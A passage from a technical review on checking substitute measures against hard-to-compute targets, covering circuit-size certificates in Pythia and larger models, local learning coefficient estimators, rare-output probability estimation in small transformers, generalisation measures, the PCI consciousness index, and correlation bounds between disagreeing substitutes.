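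Most networks are not this close to a cliff. But in a sample of 6,000 random mechanisms, 5,241 had a φ above 0.5, all by more than 0.12 bits, and the minimum effort required for the hardest 1% of these was at least 880 times the median. Near cliffs, quadrupling the effort for each network can at best halve the share of true claims that remain unsettled.

Learning the whole mechanism also takes more data than necessary when the question concerns only one number. One method in the paper estimates all the transition probabilities and accepts a claim about φ when every mechanism that fits the data satisfies it. It needed 7.5 million transitions to establish that φ was above 1.004 bits in one network, or 260,000 if the wiring was known. Another method accepts the claim once an average over all mechanisms explains the data 20 times better than any mechanism that would make the claim false. With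 known wiring, it needed 53,000 transitions.

### Circuits in ten training runs

Researchers who study the internals of language models make claims with a similar structure. He et al. measure the size of a circuit in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For example, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but, at the last word only, replaces the outputs of a few heads with their outputs from the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "John". Circuit size is the smallest number of heads whose swap succeeds on more than a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

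A small change in the model can also make the circuit size jump. If the best pair of heads succeeds on 90.1% of prompts and no single head passes the 90% threshold, the circuit size is two. If slightly more training lowers the pair's rate to 89.9%, the size becomes three or more.

The researchers looked for such changes in ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced nine of the ten runs, found training very consistent across seeds. The finished models also perform similarly, choosing the right name 91% to 99% of the time. Yet at the 90% threshold, the circuit has one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. Swapping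 the best single head succeeds on 99.4% of prompts in one model and on 23.6% in another.

Circuits also changed within a run. From step 20,000 to the end of the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The size of the smallest set found changed twelve times between successive checkpoints.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), by contrast, cites several studies in which the same kinds of circuit recur across models and scales. One example is induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. These findings are compatible with differences in circuit size, because models can use the same kind of component but need different numbers of them to pass a threshold. A statement about the kind of circuit is therefore more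 likely to carry over to another model than a statement about its exact size.

Checking either statement requires several comparable models. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a run with another seed. For most models they have no way to find out, because extra seeds and checkpoints are usually unavailable (*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2025).

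### How often a small sample misleads

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on a batch of prompts and checking whether its success rate passes the threshold. He and colleagues applied this method to 855 false claims that one fewer head would be enough in the Pythia models. With 100 prompts, the method accepted the false claims 12% of the time. For the 179 claims that were false by at most two percentage points, it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 15% of the time with 2,000.

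Ordinary sampling error explains much of this. A set of heads with a true success rate of 89% will score above 90% on about a third of batches of 100 prompts, and testing several sets makes a lucky result more likely. The certificate accepted false claims in only 0.1% of simulated audits because sampling continues until the evidence is strong enough, which can take a long time when the true rate is very close to the threshold.

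### What the researchers certified in larger models

He and colleagues also tested the method on seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which they had no table of correct answers. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they used a search to find candidate sets of attention heads and a pilot study to estimate the sets' success rates. They then wrote down their claims, and the resources they expected to need to test each one, before the first trial that counted.

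The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, and the range was meant to cover 80%. All three failures were at a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded just over 98% of the time. Every certified set passed its threshold on separate prompts.

The success rate was 220 out of 223, but the researchers registered only claims that the pilot study already supported, so most were very likely to be true. They also registered the claims in pairs, one for some number of heads and one for that number plus one, and the first implies the second. The result is better evidence that the method works and that the resources it needs are predictable than that circuits in large models are generally easy to establish.

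The certified claims say that a sufficient set of at most a certain size exists, which requires only one example. The number of possible sets, up to 10^26, hardly matters to the cost of checking that example, as long as the search proposes it early. But a search can miss the smallest set, and the certificate does nothing to make finding it easier. (Adolfi and colleagues proved that a similar search problem is NP-hard.)

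To prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, the researchers had to rule out every smaller set of heads. This took about a thousand trials for single heads, and between 110,000 and 330,000 for all pairs in the models where they tried it. They determined the exact circuit size in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For example, three models from the same family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while a smaller model and a larger one each need exactly three. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, they established only that choosing the right name takes between two and seven heads at the 90% threshold. That model has 80 million possible sets of three heads, so testing each set just twice would take 160 million trials.

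A certificate also covers only the stated intervention on the stated kind of prompt. It doesn't show that the model has no other way to solve the task, or that the same heads matter when the wording changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. The paper also warns that readers may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

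None of these results gives the φ of a language model. The success rate of trials on a circuit is easy to estimate at any scale, because each trial either succeeds or fails, but nobody can calculate φ for hundreds of interacting heads. Testing a claim about φ directly also requires knowing which mechanisms would make it false, and the paper works out that set exactly only for a special family of networks like the ones above. The results don't measure agency either, since a small circuit for recalling capitals is no evidence about whether the model pursues goals.

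### Do measures of agency have cliffs?

The cost rule applies to any quantity computed by selecting a candidate with a smooth score and then reporting something else about that candidate. When two candidates have nearly equal scores but different reported values, the cost of a claim that tells them apart depends on the gap between their scores, however far apart their reported values are. He and colleagues do not apply this rule to measures of agency, so the conclusions below are inferences from the definitions of those measures.

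Yudkowsky's optimisation power measures the rarity of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The robot that turned on nine of its ten switches scored 6.5 bits, but ten of the eleven settings counted in that score were exactly tied. If the robot even slightly prefers the setting it reached to the nine tied with it, only two settings count and the score rises to 9 bits. An observer would have to know the robot's preferences perfectly to choose between the two values.

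Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) seems to avoid the problem. For a known goal, MacDermott and colleagues select the rationality parameter that best predicts the agent's behaviour and report the accuracy of that prediction, so tied parameters give the same score. Potential empowerment is also the maximum of a single quantity, so ties do not affect it. Orseau and colleagues average over goals and mechanical rules instead of selecting one, so their probability of agency does not jump when a different one becomes the most probable. Systems with the same behaviour and different φ are no problem for MEG either, because it depends only on how a system acts and on its environment.

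But sudden jumps can still arise from how people use a score. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their question, how strongly a system pursues a goal, from that of inverse reinforcement learning, which is what the goal is. The inferred goal can change completely when two goals predict behaviour almost equally well. Their search for an unknown goal can also stop at different local maxima for two nearly identical policies, so the computed MEG could jump even where the exact value does not.

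A safety team might well combine the two questions by finding the goal that best explains a system's behaviour in familiar situations, then measuring how well that goal predicts its behaviour in new ones. Suppose one goal scores 2.00 nats in training and 1.5 nats in a new environment, while another scores 1.99 and 0.1. A tiny change in the system's training behaviour could reverse the order of the training scores, and the team's result for the new environment would fall from 1.5 to 0.1. The team could avoid this by reporting the new-environment score of every goal whose training score was close to the best.

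## Which substitutes have been checked beyond toy systems, and with what result?

Nobody can calculate φ for a large, irregularly wired network, or maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a language model that writes free text, so nobody can check a substitute for either one directly at that scale. Some other quantities are easier to check. The exact value is sometimes known for a special family of large systems, as it is for φ_s in rings of copying units. Researchers can also compute it by brute force for networks that are small by today's standards but have far more than a dozen units. When no exact value is available, they can test whether a substitute predicts something observable, such as whether a patient is conscious. None of the substitutes below measures agency, but they show how such checks turn out.

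### The local learning coefficient

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings close to the trained one usually work almost as well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly these settings run out as one demands a smaller error. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a measure of a network's effective complexity. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss, or error, is within ε of the local minimum. As ε approaches zero,

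V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. If m is 1, the last factor disappears.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². A tolerance of ε allows every w between −√ε and √ε, so the volume of allowed settings is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance sixteen times smaller leaves a quarter of the allowed settings in the first case and half in the second. If a model has d parameters and its loss is quadratic in every direction around the minimum, the LLC is d/2, so it depends only on the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC than this, because their parameters can change in many ways without changing what the network does.

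According to Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, the only known way to calculate the exact value relies on a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable in general. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n

L_n(w) is the average loss on n training examples, and w* is the trained setting. E is a weighted average over nearby settings. Each setting's weight is proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w)), with a further reduction for settings far from w*. A program samples these settings by a random walk that starts at w*. Each step combines a small move toward lower loss with a random move. Where the loss is nearly flat around w*, the random moves barely raise it, so the estimate is low.

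Without the reduction for distance, the formula gives the right answer in both simple cases. When the loss is w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

Sumio Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, such an estimate is right on average as n grows, provided the program computes E correctly. No theorem guarantees that the random walk computes E correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing proofs about such walks assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow, and that even simple two-layer linear networks exceed this limit. The estimate is therefore a proxy by Barrett and colleagues' criterion.

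### Linear networks with 100 million parameters

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. A single table could produce the same output, but the parameters of a deep network can vary in complicated ways without changing the product of its tables. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks, which made it possible to test the estimator on large systems.

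In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) estimated the coefficient for randomly generated linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates were close to the values from the formula. Until then, the estimator had recovered known values only for models with two parameters. The estimates were close whether the walk started from a minimum the researchers had constructed or from one that ordinary training had found.

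They also tried a network with two hidden layers of twenty nonlinear units. Nobody knows its exact LLC, so they compared the estimator with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two gave nearly the same results for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that the faster estimator loses little accuracy, although both methods could share an error.

The comparison with Aoyagi's formula had a flaw. A linear network has many perfect settings, which can have different LLCs, and the formula gives only the lowest, but Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at perfect settings chosen at random. For example, a model with two parameters could have a loss of w₁²·w₂⁴, which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Near the point where w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. Where both are zero, the LLC is 1/4. A correct estimate at the first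 point would therefore look twice too high when compared with the lowest value. Furman and Lau expected the values in their networks to be close, but acknowledged that they weren't certain.

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the problem by constructing settings whose LLC they could calculate. Aoyagi's formula gives the LLC at what they call special settings, which have the lowest LLC, and they tested these in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Calculating the exact LLC of an arbitrary perfect setting, which they call generic, is much harder because it requires solving a series of optimisation problems over whole numbers. They could do this only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest network tested.

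Each of the five samplers compared was right on average at some step size, but the plain version of the random walk, which Lau and colleagues had used, often failed to return a number at the step sizes that suited it best. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range and varied less from one network to another. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, and a correct ranking is enough for many uses.

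The errors also depended on the kind of setting. The plain sampler's estimates were consistently too low at special settings but accurate at generic ones, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. At 100 million parameters, only special settings have known values, so a good result at that size may not hold for other settings of the same network.

### Why a linear network may not stand for a transformer

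Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain nonlinear steps that linear networks lack. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks may not include every way a network's parameters can vary without effect. The test conditions were also ideal, because a linear function had generated the data and the researchers could therefore construct a perfect setting of the parameters. Language models learn from human text, and their training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Furman and Lau conclude that nobody can establish the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive exact values for some of those networks.

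Step size is also harder to choose on a transformer than on a linear network, because researchers don't know the correct LLC and so can't check which step size gives it. One warning sign is an estimate above d/2, which the LLC cannot exceed. With RMSPropSGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, estimates far exceed this limit if the step size is too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage, because users will notice that something is wrong.

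They then used the samplers on a four-layer transformer to track the LLC of individual attention heads during training. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent results. The plain sampler did not, and it could return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. Consistency is a much weaker property than accuracy, though, because a sampler that always doubles the true value is also consistent.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also applies the estimator to transformers and relates its estimates to how far a network can be compressed. The comparison is useful because compressibility can be measured, but compressibility isn't the exact LLC either.

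Many researchers only need to know when the LLC changes, and an estimator with a steady bias could still detect that well. Furman and Lau followed a linear network as it learned simpler functions and then more complex ones in stages, and the estimated LLC rose at each stage. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite similar work on language models of up to 100 million parameters, in which changes in the estimate accompanied changes in behaviour.

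### Counting rare outputs by brute force

Known answers do exist for another safety-relevant quantity in transformers, the probability of a rare output. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably never appear in testing, but it may well occur when millions of people use the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate the probability that a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token when the inputs come from a specified random source.

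The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough to run on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight sources. The ground truth came from counting how often each token ranked first. These networks had learned from real text and computer code, so they are much more like the systems of interest than linear networks are. But the ground truth is itself an estimate. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 appears about 43,000 times, which gives a typical error of about half a percent, while a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times, which gives a typical error of about 50%.

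Wu and Hilton then tried to estimate the same probabilities with far less computation. Two of their methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for sampling those inputs too often. If the search tries an input a thousand times as often as the original source would, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. One method (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately, and the other (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs.

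The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its scores or activations. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each set of final activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines each favouring part with every remainder. A thousand inputs provide a million combinations, some of which may produce the target even if no real input did. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which they generally aren't.

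Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimated one. A perfect estimate scores zero, and an estimate about four times too low or about fourteen times too high scores 1.70. The table gives the average loss for three of the methods.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
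| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |

Two of the methods got worse with each increase in depth, while MHIS showed no clear trend. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model but clearly worse than MHIS on the four-layer model, so choosing a method by its results on the smallest model would have meant using the wrong one on the largest. Three depths are too few to predict how the methods would perform on a hundred-layer model.

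### When the test uses the answers

These scores make the methods look better than they would be in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, replacing each estimate x with a·x^c + b. Wu and Hilton chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of tokens other than the one being scored, but a safety team would have no true probabilities for any rare token.

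The adjustment mattered because importance sampling often finds no input that produces the target, and then returns exactly zero. A zero estimate makes the loss infinite, which adding b prevents. In a real audit, the team would just see an estimated probability of zero for a dangerous output.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment, on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They scored the estimates with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

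They also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million is like passing six filters in a row, each of which lets one case in ten through. The program starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats until some produce it. Multiplying the shares that passed each filter gives the probability. The method's main weakness is that the simulated activations come from an assumed distribution that only approximates the real one.

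The ranking of the methods depended on the loss. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better, because it usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD even though its estimates are less accurate. But its advantage depends on its tendency to overestimate on these small models, and nobody has shown that it will also overestimate on others.

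In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since studied modern large models and safety-related tasks. Their method has the model write many texts in parallel and uses its internal activations to regularly shift effort towards the unfinished texts that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling gives.

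Ground truth can still be measured at this scale. Measuring a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million samples, which a well-funded laboratory could afford even for a large model. The laboratory could test its methods against such measurements for moderately rare events before using them on rarer ones. The certified circuit claims also rest on counting outcomes across samples.

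### An estimate that improves with width

A substitute's error doesn't always grow with the size of the system. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and they have random, untrained weights.

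The method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The summary always includes each unit's average activation, and can also include how pairs of units vary together and the corresponding quantities for larger groups, up to some order K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers with n units each, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. With K = 3, doubling the width eventually cuts the squared error to an eighth. The proof covers only some kinds of unit, but experiments with a more common kind, checked against 2^34 random inputs, showed the same pattern.

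This is close to an approximation in the strict sense, since the researchers know how its error changes with size. But the guarantee holds only for the average over random networks, not for each network.

Tracking larger groups of units improves the estimate in wide networks but can make it worse in narrow ones. A researcher who tested only networks with a few units per layer might therefore have rejected the version that does best at larger widths.

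Adding layers reduced the advantage over sampling, the opposite of the effect of adding units. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Whether a substitute holds up in larger systems can therefore depend on which dimension grows.

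The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of less than 30%. Drawing that many samples would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Training makes the problem much harder. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that a short summary describes the activations of a wide random network well because they stay close to a bell-shaped distribution. Training can make a few more-complex patterns important, and the method would have to track the right ones. In *AlgZoo*, the same organisation says it would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling in this way on most of the larger models in its collection, including one with only 432 parameters. A substitute that works on a large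 untrained network, such as the random one with four hidden layers and about 330,000 parameters, can therefore fail on a trained network hundreds of times smaller.

### Predicting how well a network generalises

If a target matters because of what it predicts, researchers can test the prediction without knowing the target's exact value. The largest studies of this kind concern generalisation, which is how well a network performs on examples it didn't see in training. Researchers have proposed many measures to predict this from the trained network alone, and can check them by testing the network on new examples.

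Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 image-recognition networks and compared more than 40 measures for predicting generalization. Measures of flatness, which describe how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the most successful. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that a good average can hide failures in particular settings. They looked at the worst cases, such as a change to one aspect of training on one dataset, and found no measure that was reliable in all of them.

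A more basic problem with flatness is that it can change when a network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the correct product is 1, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give exactly the same outputs, but the total curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Increasing w₁ further while keeping the product at 1 can make the curvature arbitrarily large. The LLC is 1/2 at all these settings.

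Furman and Lau confirmed that the estimated LLC has this advantage too. They rescaled the layers of small nonlinear networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to random error. But they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, which requires knowing the rescaling. In practice, the sampler would have to learn the adjustment.

The LLC also has a theoretical link to generalisation. When predictions are averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the data, the expected error on new examples exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n for a large number n of training examples. With an LLC of 500 and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.05. Ordinary training picks a single setting instead of averaging, and Furman and Lau say it is unknown whether the link still holds in that case.

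Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The changes that lowered the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) also raised accuracy on new images. This is encouraging, but the study by Dziugaite and colleagues suggests not relying on a few such comparisons, because a relationship that holds for one kind of change can reverse for another.

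### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

The most successful check against an outcome comes from medicine. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a substitute inspired by integrated information theory. PCI estimates whether a person is conscious without requiring them to speak or move.

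A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. A computer turns the recording into a table with a row for each area of the cortex and a column for each moment, marking 1 where the area responded and 0 where it didn't. The index is the table's Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of how hard it is to compress, divided by the value for a random table with the same proportion of ones. It is close to 0 for a very simple response and close to 1 for one that looks random.

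According to Barrett and colleagues, the response in deep sleep or under anaesthesia typically stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode, so it compresses well. In a conscious person, it typically spreads further and differs more from place to place. To score highly, a response must both reach many areas and differ between them, which is roughly the combination of integration and variety that the theory associates with consciousness.

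Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity*, tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, and others reported after sleep or anaesthesia what they had experienced, if anything. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error. This result somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit these same people.

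They then applied the cutoff to patients with severe brain injuries who could not communicate. Of the 38 who showed minimal but definite behavioural signs of consciousness, 36 scored above it. This is stronger evidence, since none of these patients had influenced the cutoff. Of the 43 who seemed to be in a vegetative state, with no behavioural signs of consciousness, nine also scored above it. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. The researchers had no independent way to tell. Barrett and colleagues report that PCI has since been used clinically to assess such patients.

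These results don't show that PCI tracks Φ, because nobody has computed Φ for a brain. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the quantities in its formulas, from a "weak" version, under which researchers look for measurable quantities that accompany consciousness in particular experiments. They say the results fit the weak version equally well and arguably fit rival theories too, such as one in which consciousness arises when information becomes available across the whole brain. They also doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without some form of integrated information theory.

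In the closest test on toy systems, Marshall and colleagues found only a weak relationship between average Φ and the complexity of their networks' responses to stimulation, which gives little reason to treat PCI as an estimate of Φ. Their analysis left out several steps of PCI, so the result may not apply to brains. But an index could well be excellent at recognising unconscious patients and still rank systems poorly by Φ.

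### What each check supports

Checking an estimate against exact values supports claims about the quantity being estimated, but only for systems similar to those tested. If a researcher reports that a linear network has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 500, the benchmark gives a good idea of how far off that number might be. It doesn't for a transformer, where it is safer to report that the estimate rose sharply at a certain point in training. The rare-output tests are closer to real use because they involve trained transformers, though only small ones and single tokens. They can also support claims about actual probabilities, as long as the event is common enough that its occurrences can be counted in a comparable case.

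Researchers can check a substitute against an outcome in the full-sized system, even a human brain, but the check supports only the prediction they tested. A doctor who uses PCI to decide whether an unresponsive patient may be conscious relies on its record with other patients, and that record would be just as good if integrated information theory were false. No such record supports using PCI to compare the Φ of two awake people or to look for consciousness in an octopus.

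## When does agreement on small systems support trust in large ones?

Anyone who tests a substitute on toy systems and then applies it to a large one relies on an inference of this form:

1. On every system tested, none with more than k units, the substitute tracked the target.
2. Therefore, the substitute also tracks the target on systems with far more than k units.

Agreement on small systems doesn't by itself show that a substitute will be accurate on large ones. For example, cut-one is a shortcut for Φ that tests only the cuts separating a single unit from all the others. In a system of two or three units, every division into two parts separates a single unit, so cut-one tests them all. In a system of six units it tests 6 of the 31 divisions, and in a system of fifty it tests 50 out of 5.6 × 10^14. Nilsen and colleagues found it nearly exact on networks of three to six units. But in the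 earlier system of two separate copying pairs, the cut between the pairs, which cut-one doesn't test, loses nothing, while cutting off any single unit loses 2 bits by the simple formula. A large network can consist of many clusters with few connections between them, and a test on a handful of units includes hardly any such cases.

### What could bridge the gap

Inferring from small systems to large ones requires another premise that connects the two. The most secure premise is a proof that the error stays within some limit at every size, as in the museum example, where the simple procedure never requires more than twice the minimum number of guards. Such proofs are rare for measures of agency or integration, and the existing ones are often too loose to use, like the upper limit on average Φ that Marshall and colleagues derived from D1.

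A proof can also show that a substitute fails at every size. For example, Tanabe compares a single ring of copying units with sets of separate loops. If all present states are equally likely, the total information that the present state gives about the next one is the same for every wiring, about 992 bits for 1,000 units with a reliability of 99.93%. But φ_s is 0.999 for the single ring and zero for any set of separate loops. The total therefore cannot substitute for φ_s in this family, however well it does on a random sample of other networks.

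Without a proof, a researcher can measure the error at several sizes and extrapolate, but results from small systems are rarely enough to identify the trend. Suppose a substitute's rank correlation with the target is 0.90 for networks of three units, 0.89 for four, 0.88 for five and 0.87 for six. The correlation could be falling by 0.01 with each added unit or by 0.03 with each doubling in size, since both rules give these four numbers to two decimal places. At 93 units, the first rule gives a correlation of zero and the second gives 0.75.

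Theory sometimes explains why a trend should continue from small systems to large ones. For example, the estimate of a random network's average output improves with width partly because sums over many units are steadier than sums over few. Mayeux notes that integrated information is neither an average nor a smooth function of a system's parameters, so researchers have no similar reason to expect its substitutes to improve with size.

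Agreement on small systems may also support trust in large ones if there is a reason for the substitute and the target to move together, and that reason still applies to the large systems. Children with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and more schooling, but among ten-year-olds the correlation mostly disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe relying on such a correlation as ignoring a shared cause. In the tests of integrated information, the number of units may be a shared cause, as age is for the children, and any part of the correlation that came from size would not help to compare two language models of equal size.

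Finally, the large systems may resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter. This is the premise researchers most often leave unstated, and it is hard to check without knowing which respects matter. Nilsen and colleagues varied the wiring of their networks but not the noise, the thresholds or the type of unit, all of which they list as open questions. The premise is most plausible for PCI, the index based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, because doctors use it on brains much like those in the tests.

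The table gives a judgement of which premises hold for the main cases so far.

| Substitute and target | Proved bound at every size | Error measured at several sizes | Shared reason | Tested systems resemble those of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ*, for peak Φ | No | No; the results pool all sizes | Partly; both measure what a cut destroys, but they cut differently | No |
| D1, for average Φ | Upper limit, far too loose | No | For low scores only | No |
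| Search for an unknown goal, for MEG | Lower bound only | No | Yes; same formula | No |
| EELMA, for effective empowerment | No | No | Yes; same formula | No |
| LLaMA classifier, for goal-directedness | No | No | No | No |
| Sampling, for the local learning coefficient | No | Yes, up to 100 million parameters | Yes; theory links the two | Linear networks only |
| Rare-output methods, for the true probability | No | Three depths | Depends on the method | Partly; small trained transformers |
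| Layer-by-layer estimate, for average output | Yes, on average over random networks | Yes, in width and depth | Yes | Random networks only |
| PCI, for whether a patient is conscious | No | Not needed; the tests used whole brains | Partly | Yes |

The substitutes for agency do worst. A shared formula is an advantage for EELMA and the goal search, but it shows only that they target the right quantity. It doesn't show how large their errors are on a large system.

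### What disagreement between substitutes proves

Nobody knows the target's value on a large system, but a researcher can compute two substitutes and compare them. Agreement is weak evidence that either one tracks the target, because both may share a flaw. Two substitutes can even correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with the target. Disagreement is more informative. If both substitutes followed the target closely, they couldn't differ much from each other, so a large difference means that at least one of them doesn't.

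Let A and B be the substitutes and T the target, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between A and B, and let a and b be their correlations with T. A table of correlations has to be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative variance. Apply this to A + B − (a + b)T:

variance = 2 + 2r + (a + b)² − 2(a + b)² = 2 + 2r − (a + b)² ≥ 0

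Rearranging gives

(a + b)/2 ≤ √((1 + r)/2)

If two substitutes have correlation r with each other, the average of their correlations with the target can't exceed √((1 + r)/2), so they can't both exceed it. This limit is 0.71 for r = 0, 0.87 for r = 0.5 and 0.5 for r = −0.5. It also applies to rank correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks. Piérard, in *Toolkit*, offers a calculator that covers both kinds.

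The limit holds for any target, including one that nobody has defined yet. On the WebArena websites, estimated empowerment and task success had a rank correlation of 0.39 across models and sites, so they can't both have a rank correlation above 0.83 with the agents' "true" capability, however that is defined. In the two-unit network with shared noise, stochastic interaction rises steadily and integrated synergy ψ falls steadily as the noise correlation rises from 0.3 towards 1, so their rank correlation is −1. If one measure ranks these networks correctly, the other ranks them in reverse. The six measures that Mediano and colleagues compared agreed more closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.77 on the eight-unit networks, so the limit allows any two of them to each have a rank correlation as high as 0.94 with the target.

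Running the argument in the other direction shows how much disagreement is compatible with a good record. In Arav, Hall and Li (2008), in *A Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for triples of vectors*, the same condition on three correlations takes the form of a rule about angles, and solving it for r gives

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Φ* and D1 had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 with peak Φ, so their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.35. Without the easy networks, both correlations with peak Φ fall to 0.70. The lowest possible correlation between Φ* and D1 then drops to −0.02, which means they could be unrelated.

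This minimum can help detect when a substitute has become less accurate. If two substitutes each correlate 0.9 with the target on toy systems, they must correlate at least 0.62 with each other there. If they correlate only 0.2 with each other on large systems, at least one has become less accurate, and the researcher can learn this without knowing the target's value for any large system. This check works only if the substitutes were very accurate on toy systems. For two that each correlated 0.70 with the target, the minimum is about −0.02, so the check would rarely detect a decline.

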